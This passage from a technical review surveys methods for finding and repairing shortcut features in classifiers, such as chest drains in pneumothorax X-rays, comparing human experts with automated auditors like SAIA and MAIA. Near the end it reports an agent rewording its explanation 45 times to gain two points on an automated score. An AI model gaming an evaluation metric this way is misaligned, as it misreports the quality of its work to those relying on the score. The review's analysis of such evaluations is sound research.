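| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier whose answers match gender 50% of the time gives no information about gender. The repaired classifier came close to 50%, and did almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

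The researchers' judgement was evidently useful. When they instead used gender labels to find the 55 features with the most influence on gender prediction and switched those off, worst-group accuracy reached only 62.9%. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also used this kind of automatic selection in place of a human reader. But it needs balanced examples with gender labels, which an auditor who has not thought of gender will not have.

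Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. Their experiment does not quite test this, because they planted the gender shortcut themselves and knew about it when they read the features. It also takes no special training to recognise that a feature concerns women, whereas it does to recognise that a mark on an X-ray is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

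Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two larger language models. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
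| Linear probe on a few SAE features | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |

The middle column shows the problem from the drain example in a real classifier. With the gender features turned off, the Gemma-2-2B classifier's answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time, so it had nearly stopped using gender, but it still got most of its worst group wrong. Retraining then more than doubled its accuracy on that group, so the diagnosis was right, but turning off the features had only partly repaired the model.

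The simple linear probe did about as well as retrained SHIFT on the largest model, so tracing each feature's causal effect may add little there. Yin and colleagues also offer a faster way to choose the features, which took 107 seconds on that model, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time people spent reading the 59 or 71 selected features, and in an expert's repair that reading would probably take longer than the computation.

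### CBDebug

SHIFT retrains on the same biased data, which encourages the model to relearn the shortcut in another way. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, try to prevent this in concept bottleneck models. A person first marks the concepts the model should not use, such as "beach" or "forest" in a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The program removes those concepts and then runs a procedure called CBDebug.

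1. **Label.** It records how strongly each marked concept is active in every training image. One judgement, that "forest" is irrelevant, thus becomes an estimated label for thousands of images.
2. **Reweight.** It makes a copy of these records with the classes shuffled, which breaks any link between background and class. It then trains a second classifier to tell shuffled records from real ones. If η is the estimated probability that an image's record comes from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight u = η/(1 − η). Rare combinations, such as a waterbird in a forest, get large weights.
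3. **Augment.** It adds marked concepts to some images without changing their class, for instance by pasting patches of bamboo onto a picture of a waterbird on water. It mostly picks images with low weights, since these are the ones that fit the shortcut.
4. **Retrain.** It trains the model further on the altered images, using the weights.

Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights that resulted from one participant's feedback. If the marked concepts indicated the background perfectly, one could also calculate the weights that would fully remove the correlation between class and background. Of the 4,795 training images, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If class and background were unrelated, 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 ≈ 825 images would show waterbirds on land. Only 56 do, so each should have a weight of 825/56 ≈ 14.7.

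| Training images | Number | Weight from feedback | Weight that removes the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The feedback moved the weights in the right direction, but for the rare groups it moved them only about half as far as necessary. Even so, waterbirds pictured on land rose from 5% to 39% of the total weight on waterbird images.

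Six computer science graduate students each took part in one session. They marked concepts in two kinds of model, one that uses image patches as concepts and one that uses words. Each kind had one version trained on the bird pictures and another on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures in which the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table shows the average worst-group accuracy.

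| Repair | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, patches | Birds, words | Cats and dogs, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved all four models, and a fair test compares it with ordinary retraining. The largest gain, 26 points, is also the least certain, because that model's results had a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. Concept removal alone made both word-based models worse. These models used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in the patch-based models, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect that they had relied on the shortcut instead of the proper evidence.

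The sessions tested whether feedback can repair a model more than whether people can discover a fault. The instructions explained shortcuts with the example of wolves in snow and asked the students to look for irrelevant concepts. The researchers had also planted some suspicious words on the list. The students needed no knowledge of birds to recognize "beach" as irrelevant.

The two students who marked each model often disagreed about the words. Their average agreement was 51% for birds and 45% for cats and dogs, compared with 98% and 82% for image patches. CBDebug still helped on average. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the details of a diagnosis are right, since quite different lists of words can lead to an improvement.

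Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5, now an old language model, mark the word concepts, and it marked more of them than the students did. After CBDebug, worst-group accuracy for birds was 58.3% with GPT-3.5's feedback and 51.9% with the students'. For cats and dogs, it was 87.5% with GPT-3.5's feedback and 89.3% with the students'. Given how much the results varied, neither source was clearly better.

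The feedback on two further datasets was entirely automated. For a model that had relied on gender to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. For skin lesions, where known shortcuts include rulers and ink marks, AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, which is still not far above guessing. This was the only medical test, and no dermatologist took part.

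### How one shortcut replaces another

When Enouen and Galhotra removed the marked concepts and retrained normally, the word-based models used substitutes. "Forest" and "tree" had been among the top five concepts for landbirds, and "bamboo" replaced them. For cats, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

This happens because removing a concept from the model leaves the correlation in the data. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, compared with 10% of other patients, and monitoring wires appear on 90% of films with a drain and 20% of films without one. The wires will then appear on 76% of films with a collapsed lung (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 27% of other films. A model that can no longer use the drain can do quite well in training by using the wires.

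Reweighting prevents this by making drains equally common in both groups. If drains appear on 50% of the films in each group, the wires will appear on 55% of the films in each, because in this example they depend only on the drain. The wires then won't help the model distinguish the groups. A shortcut unrelated to the drain, such as noise from a particular scanner, would be as useful to the model as before.

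CBDebug did not remove every odd cue either. In the repaired hair-colour model, the top five concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house" as well as "dark color". An auditor would have to inspect the repaired model and perhaps repair it again.

### New training images from people's concepts

Chai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, use crowdworkers' feedback to create new training data. In their method, AACA, crowdworkers see a heat map for an image the model misclassified, then write down the concept that misled the model and one it should have used. In one example, the model mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the suggested concept was "camera". An image generator then makes pictures of art studios with cameras. AACA adds to the training data the pictures that are hardest for the model to classify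 and look least like the misleading concept, then retrains the model.

Chai and colleagues collected annotations for 240 images and tested AACA on 12 kinds of indoor scene. Accuracy rose from 86.75% to 89.92% with 1,500 new pictures. Without the selection step, it never exceeded 87.58%, so choosing good pictures accounted for much of the gain. When GPT-4 supplied the concepts, accuracy reached 87.42%. Chai and colleagues conclude that people are still necessary. However, they asked GPT-4 only for typical features of each scene, and much stronger models now exist.

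It is also unclear whether AACA repaired any shortcuts. Chai and colleagues report overall accuracy but not worst-group accuracy, and a model may improve simply because it has more useful pictures to learn from. In the camera example, hundreds of pictures of art studios with cameras could even teach the model a new shortcut, since a camera doesn't make a room an art studio.

### Repairs that fail although the bug is real

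Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on image classifiers with known shortcuts:

- **DFR** retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups on which it does badly.
- **P-ClArC** removes the shortcut's direction from the model's activations.
- **RR-ClArC** penalises sensitivity to that direction, as described above.
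- **CFKD** generates counterfactual images that change the model's answer and asks a "teacher" whether the class has really changed. If it has not, the image joins the training data under its original class.

The task was deliberately hard. In most tests, each group that contradicted the shortcut had only eight training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in four of the nine tests. In these results, the methods that need group labels had accurate ones.

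| Task and shortcut | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, watermark | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

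CFKD, which Bender helped develop, had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests. But on the tissue images, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6% for the same model. Someone who tried only CFKD might have wrongly concluded that the colour tint was not the problem. DFR would have given the same false impression about the watermark.

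Some of these failures have simple explanations. DFR retrained on as few as 32 images, which the model had usually memorised already. The model made no errors on them, so retraining had almost nothing to correct.

Several of the methods also require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heat maps. It worked well for a bright or dark background, but it could not separate the faces by gender and sometimes grouped them by background colour instead. A domain expert could supply the labels directly, at least for a visible cue, but the study did not test this. It even used a model trained on balanced data as the teacher in CFKD, a role meant for an expert.

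It was also hard to choose among the repaired models, because outside the follicle data each rare group had only two validation images. Measured accuracy on a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a good repair could look useless by chance, or a poor one perfect. A hospital with very few films of undrained collapsed lungs would have the same problem, and its radiologists might have to find and label more of them before anyone could tell whether a repair had worked.

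## How do automated auditors look for the same bugs?

Some automated auditors compare a classifier's accuracy on different groups of images. Others run experiments on altered inputs or examine the network's internal features. These auditors can often identify a planted bug without human help. It is mostly unknown how often they also report bugs in models that have none, because their developers usually test them only on faulty models.

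### Grouping a classifier's errors

The collapsed lungs without drains that the radiologist noticed among a network's mistakes are an error slice. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error slice as a group of cases that share a recognisable attribute and that the classifier gets wrong much more often than the rest of the class. A program that looks for error slices has to find these groups and describe in words what their members have in common.

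An earlier method, Domino, represents each image as a list of numbers, clusters the errors whose numbers are similar, and then picks a caption for each cluster. Chen, Li and Xu (2023) object in *HiBug* that images can look alike to a person but have very different numbers, so a cluster may have no clear description. Their program starts with the descriptions instead of the clusters.

1. The user asks ChatGPT for attributes relevant to the task. For a classifier that detects lipstick in photographs of faces, these include age, gender and hair colour.
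2. BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, examines a representative sample of the photographs and lists the values of each attribute, such as "blonde" and "brown".
3. BLIP then gives every photograph a value for every attribute.
4. The program computes the classifier's accuracy for each value and each combination of values, and reports the groups with low accuracy.
5. It suggests a cause. If the group is uncommon in the training data, the program calls it a rare case. If the classifier gives the same answer for most images with some attribute, the program reports a spurious correlation.

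Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on a lipstick classifier that they had trained on biased data to associate lipstick with women. HiBug reported the association with gender and listed sad and pensive faces as rare cases. In one group where the classifier did poorly, pensive young white men with brown hair and no beard or makeup, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 91% overall.

HiBug was also tested on dcbench, a public collection of models with planted faults. In 457 of its problems, the model's predictions correlated above 0.7 with an irrelevant feature. HiBug identified the right attribute, such as gender, in 84.9% of these and the exact feature, such as "male", in 72.6%. It was not tested on the other 423 problems, where the correlation was weaker. In a separate test on 99 models with a rare case, it identified the case or a subtype of it 80.8% of the time.

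Chen and colleagues did not measure false alarms on clean models. One reason to expect some is chance. If a classifier is 90% accurate on every kind of image, about 7% of groups of ten images will have three or more errors, which puts their accuracy at least 20 points below average. An auditor that reports every group this far below average would flag about 70 out of 1,000 groups of ten.

A follow-up by Chen and colleagues suggests that a group's apparent weakness can be exaggerated. They took the groups at least 20 points below the model's overall accuracy and found new images that matched the descriptions. For the lipstick classifier, accuracy on the new images was only about 10 points below average, so at least half of the apparent weakness had disappeared. The result was similar for a classifier of ten kinds of everyday image. For a classifier of retail products, the gap was still 24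 points, so those weaknesses were probably real.

The second reason is that HiBug looks for correlations in the classifier's answers without testing their cause. Suppose 80% of the women in the test photographs wear lipstick. A perfect classifier would answer "lipstick" for 80% of them, and a program that reports any association above 0.7 would flag it for relying on gender. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods that look for error slices do not aim to show which shortcut features the model uses or where they appear in the image.

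HiBug can also miss a bug if neither ChatGPT nor the user proposes the right attribute. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not suggest useful attributes for an uncommon task. To find the drain problem, ChatGPT would have to list drains as an attribute of chest X-rays, and BLIP would have to recognise them. Users can add attributes by hand, but then they have to supply the hypothesis themselves.

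Newer methods address parts of this. The multimodal framework adds written reports and patient metadata to the images, which might help with drains because a radiologist's report may mention them. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which works on concept bottleneck models, finds the concepts that contribute most to the errors, clusters the errors by the values of those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts most responsible for it. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes patterns of failure and the program checks them statistically. GH-ESD also includes a useful alternative to planted bugs, a set of real failures that experts annotated, mostly from models that locate objects in images.

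### An agent that runs its own experiments

An auditor that can create new images can directly test what causes a classifier's behavior. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that does this by using a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write and run code for experiments on an image classifier. Given a vase classifier, for example, SAIA works as follows.

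1. **Propose.** The agent looks at the real photographs with the highest "vase" scores and lists attributes that might explain them, such as flowers in the vase.
2. **Experiment.** It generates pictures from written descriptions and edits existing ones, for example to change the flowers or the background. It then obtains the classifier's scores.
3. **Conclude.** It revises its list in light of the scores and runs more experiments until it settles on a description of what the classifier relies on.
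4. **Predict.** A separate copy of the language model uses this description to write prompts for ten vase pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator produces the pictures.
5. **Check.** The classifier scores the new pictures. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA reports its conclusion. Otherwise, the agent examines the pictures that contradict the prediction and starts again.

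In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier favoured teddy bears in "educational settings". The check showed that the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent changed its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds. Li and colleagues set a limit of ten rounds, which cost about $3.

In the fourth step, the description has to predict scores for pictures the agent has not yet seen, which is a stricter test than whether an explanation sounds plausible. Schirris and colleagues tested explanations of a cancer-risk model in much the same way. SAIA's forerunner, MAIA, ran experiments but did not check its conclusion this way.

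### How the 130 test models work

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models whose reliance they knew exactly. They did not train these models on biased data. They built each one by combining an existing object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. For a "bird" model that relies on beaches, the rule is:

- If there is no bird, return a low random score.
- If there is a bird on a beach, return the detector's score s.
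- If there is a bird anywhere else, return (1 − α)s.

A larger α means stronger reliance. With s = 0.8, a bird away from the beach would score 0.08 if α is 0.9, and 0.40 if α is 0.5. (The paper calls α the factor that multiplies the score, but this would make a larger α mean weaker reliance, contrary to its results.)

The attributes include an object's colour or material, its surroundings, and the age or gender of the person using it. Thirty of the models reverse a stereotype. For example, one apron detector gives higher scores when a man wears the apron. These thirty models test whether the agent examines the model or guesses a familiar bias. SAIA did worse on them, though it still improved from one round to the next. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations interfered.

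This design gives precise control, but it makes the task simpler than most real audits. Each model follows one rule written in words, whereas a trained network may rely partly on a tube, partly on the wires beside it, and partly on the disease.

In their main results, Li and colleagues measured how well SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores, rather than reporting a simple hit rate. The predictions improved with more rounds. They also asked another language model, GPT-4, whether SAIA's description or a rival method's was closer to the true rule. When reliance was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, which is a modest advantage because 50% would be a tie.

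Tests on ten extra models with two attributes each show how often the agent found the right answer. Five models gave a high score only when both attributes were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. For the other five, either attribute was enough.

| Agent and type of model | Found both attributes | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA, both attributes needed | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
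| SAIA, either attribute enough | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| MAIA, both attributes needed | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MAIA, either attribute enough | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

SAIA's success rates of 80% and 20% are each based on five models. Li and colleagues think the agent does badly when either attribute alone is enough because it stops after finding one. That can explain only one of the four failures, since the agent found neither attribute in the other three.

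A likelier reason is that changing one thing at a time doesn't work well on these models. If a wooden bench on a beach scores high, the score stays high when the bench is moved to a park, because it is still wooden, or made of metal, because it is still on a beach. Each experiment therefore suggests that the attribute it changed doesn't matter. For the bench model, SAIA concluded that it favoured "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". A pneumothorax classifier that responds to either a drain or a clear pleural line would be hard to audit for the same reason.

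### SAIA's dependence on image generators

SAIA can only test what its image generator can draw, and generators have their own biases. The one Li and colleagues used almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. An agent testing whether a tie detector relies on the presence of men could easily miss the effect, because the generator would rarely produce images of anyone else wearing a tie.

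Li and colleagues deliberately made this problem worse by controlling how often "a person" in the agent's prompts became "a man" or "a woman". The agent found the tie detector's reliance on men at every setting, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. In another test, they returned unrelated images for half of the agent's picture requests. The agent noticed the mismatch in 80% of these cases and ignored the images or changed its approach. Both results are encouraging, but the first comes from a single model.

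SAIA also reported previously undocumented cues in two widely used models. It found that CLIP gives higher "teacher" scores to pictures with a classroom background, and that YOLOv8, which detects objects for self-driving cars, gives pedestrians higher confidence scores when there is a crosswalk. Li and colleagues checked these findings on real photographs. Each pair of numbers shows the average score with and without the cue.

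| Target | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

The gaps in generated images and real photographs always had the same direction, but their sizes differed. The gap for wine glasses shrank from 0.06 to 0.01, while the gap for pedestrians doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Generated images were therefore a poor guide to how serious a reliance was. The real photographs are not a definitive measure either, because photographs with and without a crosswalk also differ in other ways. For medical images, the generator would have to produce convincing X-rays with and without a drain, and Li and colleagues tested only everyday scenes.

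SAIA's false-alarm rate is unknown because all 130 models have a planted reliance, but its design makes false alarms likely. The agent is instructed to "reveal biases in the classifier's behavior", which implies that biases exist. If no hypothesis passes the check within ten rounds, SAIA still returns the one that came closest. It would therefore always report something on a sound model, unless a person looked at the score and rejected it.

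Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an agent built on a current model would probably find more bugs. It might also be less likely to report a bias that isn't there, but only a test on clean models could show this.

### Editing text

*UNMASK* tests a classifier by rewriting sentences to remove a suspected cue, which is easier than editing an image. First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that seem unrelated to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so the program can check the whole dataset for it. The program keeps a pattern as a suspected cue only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then examines the texts that contain the cue but don't have the associated label, like the healthy patients with a drain. The program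 goes on to the rewriting test only if the classifier gives these texts the associated label unusually often.

UNMASK found ten patterns when run on a toxic-comment classifier. Six contained words for demographic groups, and together they covered all eight hand-labelled groups in the dataset except "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranked single words by their association with toxicity found only insults and none of the eight groups. Retraining the classifier's last layer on examples balanced with UNMASK's patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier research had achieved with hand-labelled groups.

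The rewriting test confirmed that the classifier used all ten patterns, but one of them, derogatory language, is not a shortcut because it is good evidence that a comment is toxic. UNMASK also cannot find a shortcut that is hard to express as a line of code, such as an author's style.

No experiment tested models known to be clean. The closest was the film-review experiment, where UNMASK rejected every candidate, but that result isn't a general false-alarm rate.

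### A language model screens features of chest X-rays

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had a language model look for the chest-drain shortcut. They trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They trained only a single linear layer, on top of RAD-DINO, a network already trained on X-rays.

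The audit and repair went as follows.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the films with a collapsed lung from the others.
2. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the five training films that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted. It described what the feature marked and scored how spurious it was from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly something else).
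3. They kept the 38 features with a score of at least 8. These included tubes, the wires of heart monitors, printed text and the borders of the image.
4. They used these features to sort another 600 films into those that strongly showed the suspicious cues and those that did not. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction inside the network, and they added up to seven more directions to capture variation in the cues.
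5. They trained the classifier again with a penalty on any reliance on these directions, much as RR-ClArC penalises reliance on one concept.

In a second version of the audit, the instructions told the language model about the drains and asked it to find tubes. This version kept 24 features, 18 of which were also among the 38.

The classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% with ordinary training on the confounded films and 56.0% with training on balanced films. Training against the features that the language model chose matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases, with either set of instructions.

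This result is striking because the language model never saw a drain label. The directions it led to also almost entirely contained the direction that Fel and colleagues computed from real drain labels. But Fel and colleagues did use drain labels to balance the pool from which the 600 films came, and to choose the settings, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on validation films. A hospital that had never thought of drains could not balance its films or choose its settings this way.

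The test set was also small. It had 100 patients, 25 in each group, so 33.3% and 56.0% correspond to about 8 and 14 correct diagnoses. One more correct diagnosis would raise a group's accuracy by four points, so a small advantage over balanced training could easily be due to chance. Even 56.0% is poor for a yes-or-no question, where random guessing would average 50%.

It is less clear whether the language model discovered anything. The general instructions did not mention drains, but they listed medical devices, image borders and printed text as examples of spurious cues. The model's training data probably included research on the drain problem, so its result is no better evidence of discovery than that of the coding agent, which the clinician had warned.

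The language model judged only whether a cue was legitimate, not whether the classifier used it. The features it examined came from RAD-DINO and would be the same for a sound classifier built on that network. If Fel and colleagues had repeated the audit for a classifier trained on balanced films, the language model would probably have flagged some of the same features. They did not test a sound classifier, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

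### Using the classifier's mistakes to find its shortcuts

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a language model. It needs a trained classifier, images with ordinary class labels, and enough misclassified images to learn from. It is based on the observation that a missed case usually contains real evidence of its class but may lack the shortcut, while a false positive may contain the shortcut without the real evidence.

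The first step breaks the network's activations into concepts that nobody has to name beforehand. The method takes patches of the images that the classifier assigned to one class, and finds a small set of directions w that can approximate each activation vector a:

a ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uᵣwᵣ, with every u ≥ 0

A concept is active in an image if its u is above zero. For each mistake, the method then changes the activations, not the network's weights, by one step towards the right answer:

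a′ = a − d∇L

Here L is the loss for the correct label, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the activations, and d is the step size. The method breaks a′ into the same concepts and records which ones appeared or disappeared. A concept's bias score is the average of the net rate at which the step adds it to missed cases and the net rate at which the step removes it from false positives.

Suppose a pneumothorax classifier has missed 20 collapsed lungs and produced 10 false positives.

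| Concept | Added to missed cases | Removed from false positives | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70 |
| Pleural line | 5 of 20 | 1 of 10 | (0.25 + 0.10)/2 = 0.18 |

Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, so they would flag the drain and not the pleural line. Their method resembles Abid and colleagues' search for concepts that would correct a mistake, but it doesn't require a prepared library. If many of the missed patients had only a faint pleural line, correcting those mistakes might mean adding more pleural line, and the method would then wrongly flag a genuine sign of disease.

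They tested the method on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, the background matched the bird 95% of the time. The method flagged about four concepts per model, and the pictures that activated them most showed plants for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. Switching these concepts off, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave 43.7%, so the choice of concepts mattered. Methods that retrain with background labels have reached 87% to 93%, although with a larger network.

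The results were harder to interpret for a blond-hair classifier that used gender as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the flagged concepts were only weakly related to gender. Some showed hair, eyes or lips. Vitry and colleagues suggest that one hair concept may represent length or shape, which could be a proxy for gender. But the pictures also show blond hair, so a person has to decide whether the concept is a shortcut or what the classifier is supposed to detect.

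Unlike Li and colleagues or Fel and colleagues, they tested clean models, which were classifiers of handwritten digits trained on images whose colour had nothing to do with the digit. The method still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per clean model, depending on the images used for the audit. It flagged 2.7 to 5.7 in models that had learned a colour shortcut.

Vitry and colleagues conclude that the method does not find biases where none exist, since the concepts flagged in clean models had almost no correlation with colour and none scored above 0.7. But they used a threshold of 0.55 for their repairs, and at that threshold the average clean model had at least one false alarm. Repairs based on these false alarms lowered the clean models' average worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one set of audit images and to 75.5% with the other, though the results varied a lot between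 runs. A threshold of 0.7 would have avoided the false alarms but missed more real shortcuts. The method also missed the association between grey and the digit nine in every run.

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) also included a control in their tests, assembling some sets of recordings with a spurious correlation and others without one. Their program finds which moments in a recording led to each prediction and looks for sounds that recur at those moments. It revealed, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to recognise applause. The people who audit the program's results decide whether such a cue is a fault.

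## Do experts or automated auditors find more, and can they work together?

No study appears to have given domain experts and automated auditors the same classifiers and counted the bugs each found. A fair test would need classifiers with planted bugs, clean controls, and auditors who did not know which were which. Some of the nearest studies compare a program with people, but the people are interpretability researchers and their task is to describe parts of a network. Another uses clinical models with planted flaws, but no clinician audits them.

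### MAIA and eight researchers

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the forerunner of SAIA, and made an early comparison between it and human experts. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, which is now long out of date. To describe a neuron (a single unit of a network), it looked at the photographs that activated the neuron most, generated and edited pictures to test its hypotheses, and revised those hypotheses based on the neuron's response. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of the neurons using the same tools and instructions.

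One test used 85 artificial neurons for which the researchers knew the right description. Crowdworkers saw the right description next to two candidates and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to the human one 53% of the time. People had described only about 21 of these neurons, and with ten judges for each comparison the margin of error would be around seven points, so this is a tie. (The paper gives a far smaller margin.)

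For real neurons, a program used each description to pick images that should activate the neuron. A higher average activation means a better description. MILAN is an older program that describes a neuron from a fixed set of images, without running experiments.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

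The researchers did better on one network, and the results on the other two were close. When Rott Shaham and colleagues adjusted for each neuron's range, the researchers still led on ResNet-152 (2.34 to 1.63), but MAIA led on CLIP (1.9 to 1.4).

So a 2024 agent could roughly match specialists at describing neurons. But describing a neuron well isn't enough to find a bug, since the neuron may have no effect on a diagnosis. The appendix to *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* also describes confirmation bias in the agent. In one case, MAIA generated a single underwater picture that activated a neuron strongly, then gave a description specific to that picture without testing any alternative. Some of the machine-learning practitioners who looked for bugs in the bird classifier made the same mistake.

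### Why people scored 58% and programs more than 80%

People seem to do much worse than automated methods in a 2026 forum report by Parkhamchuk and Payne, which compares explanations of 27 SAE features in a small language model. Interpretability researchers wrote one set of explanations, and could test their own prompts and turn features up or down. An agent with similar tools wrote another. The third came from Delphi, a fixed pipeline in which a language model is given texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. In the report's summary, people score 58%, the agent 82% and Delphi 84%.

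These three numbers measure different things. The first is a detection score, for which a language model reads the explanation and predicts which sentences activate the feature. The other two are averages of three scores.

| Score | Researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (which sentences) | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing (which words) | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding (similarity of texts) | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
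| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

People's average score is 14 points below the agent's, not 24. The gap is still large, but the scoring method may explain much of it. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "so far". Delphi's explanation was just that phrase, and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation added "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that people who investigate carefully also find the weaker and messier activations, and that the language model doing the scoring handles the resulting qualifications poorly.

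This is plausible but has not been independently established. The researchers wrote their explanations to satisfy the project's own five criteria, so it isn't surprising that they look better by those criteria. The post also doesn't state how many researchers took part. But the agent's behaviour supports the complaint about the scores. On one feature, it tested four theories and then tried 45 rewordings of its answer to gain two percentage points.

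The scores measure how well a language model can apply an explanation, but a physician auditing a classifier needs an explanation that a physician can apply. This experiment didn't test the explanations on people.

### Agents that explain circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) takes a closer look at an apparent tie between an automated agent and human researchers in explaining circuits, which are groups of components in a network that together carry out some task. In one well-known example, a language model reads that Mary and John went to a store, and has to supply "Mary" as the person John gave a drink to. Human researchers had already worked out what each component does in six such circuits. Haklay and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the same components, and another language model judged whether its explanations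 matched the published ones.

The agent looked competitive with the experts, although it did not consistently match them. Closer examination made the result much harder to interpret.

Some of the expert answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most strongly to that word only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with this label would lose marks, perhaps unfairly.

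Claude also knew at least one of the answers from memory. When asked about the Mary-and-John circuit without any experiments, it listed the components and their functions. For another circuit, it could guess a mechanism close to the published one. A researcher could easily have missed this prior knowledge, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the audit and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. But the agent also relied on the experimental results. When Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced them with shuffled ones, its accuracy fell substantially once more than about 70% of the signal was noise.

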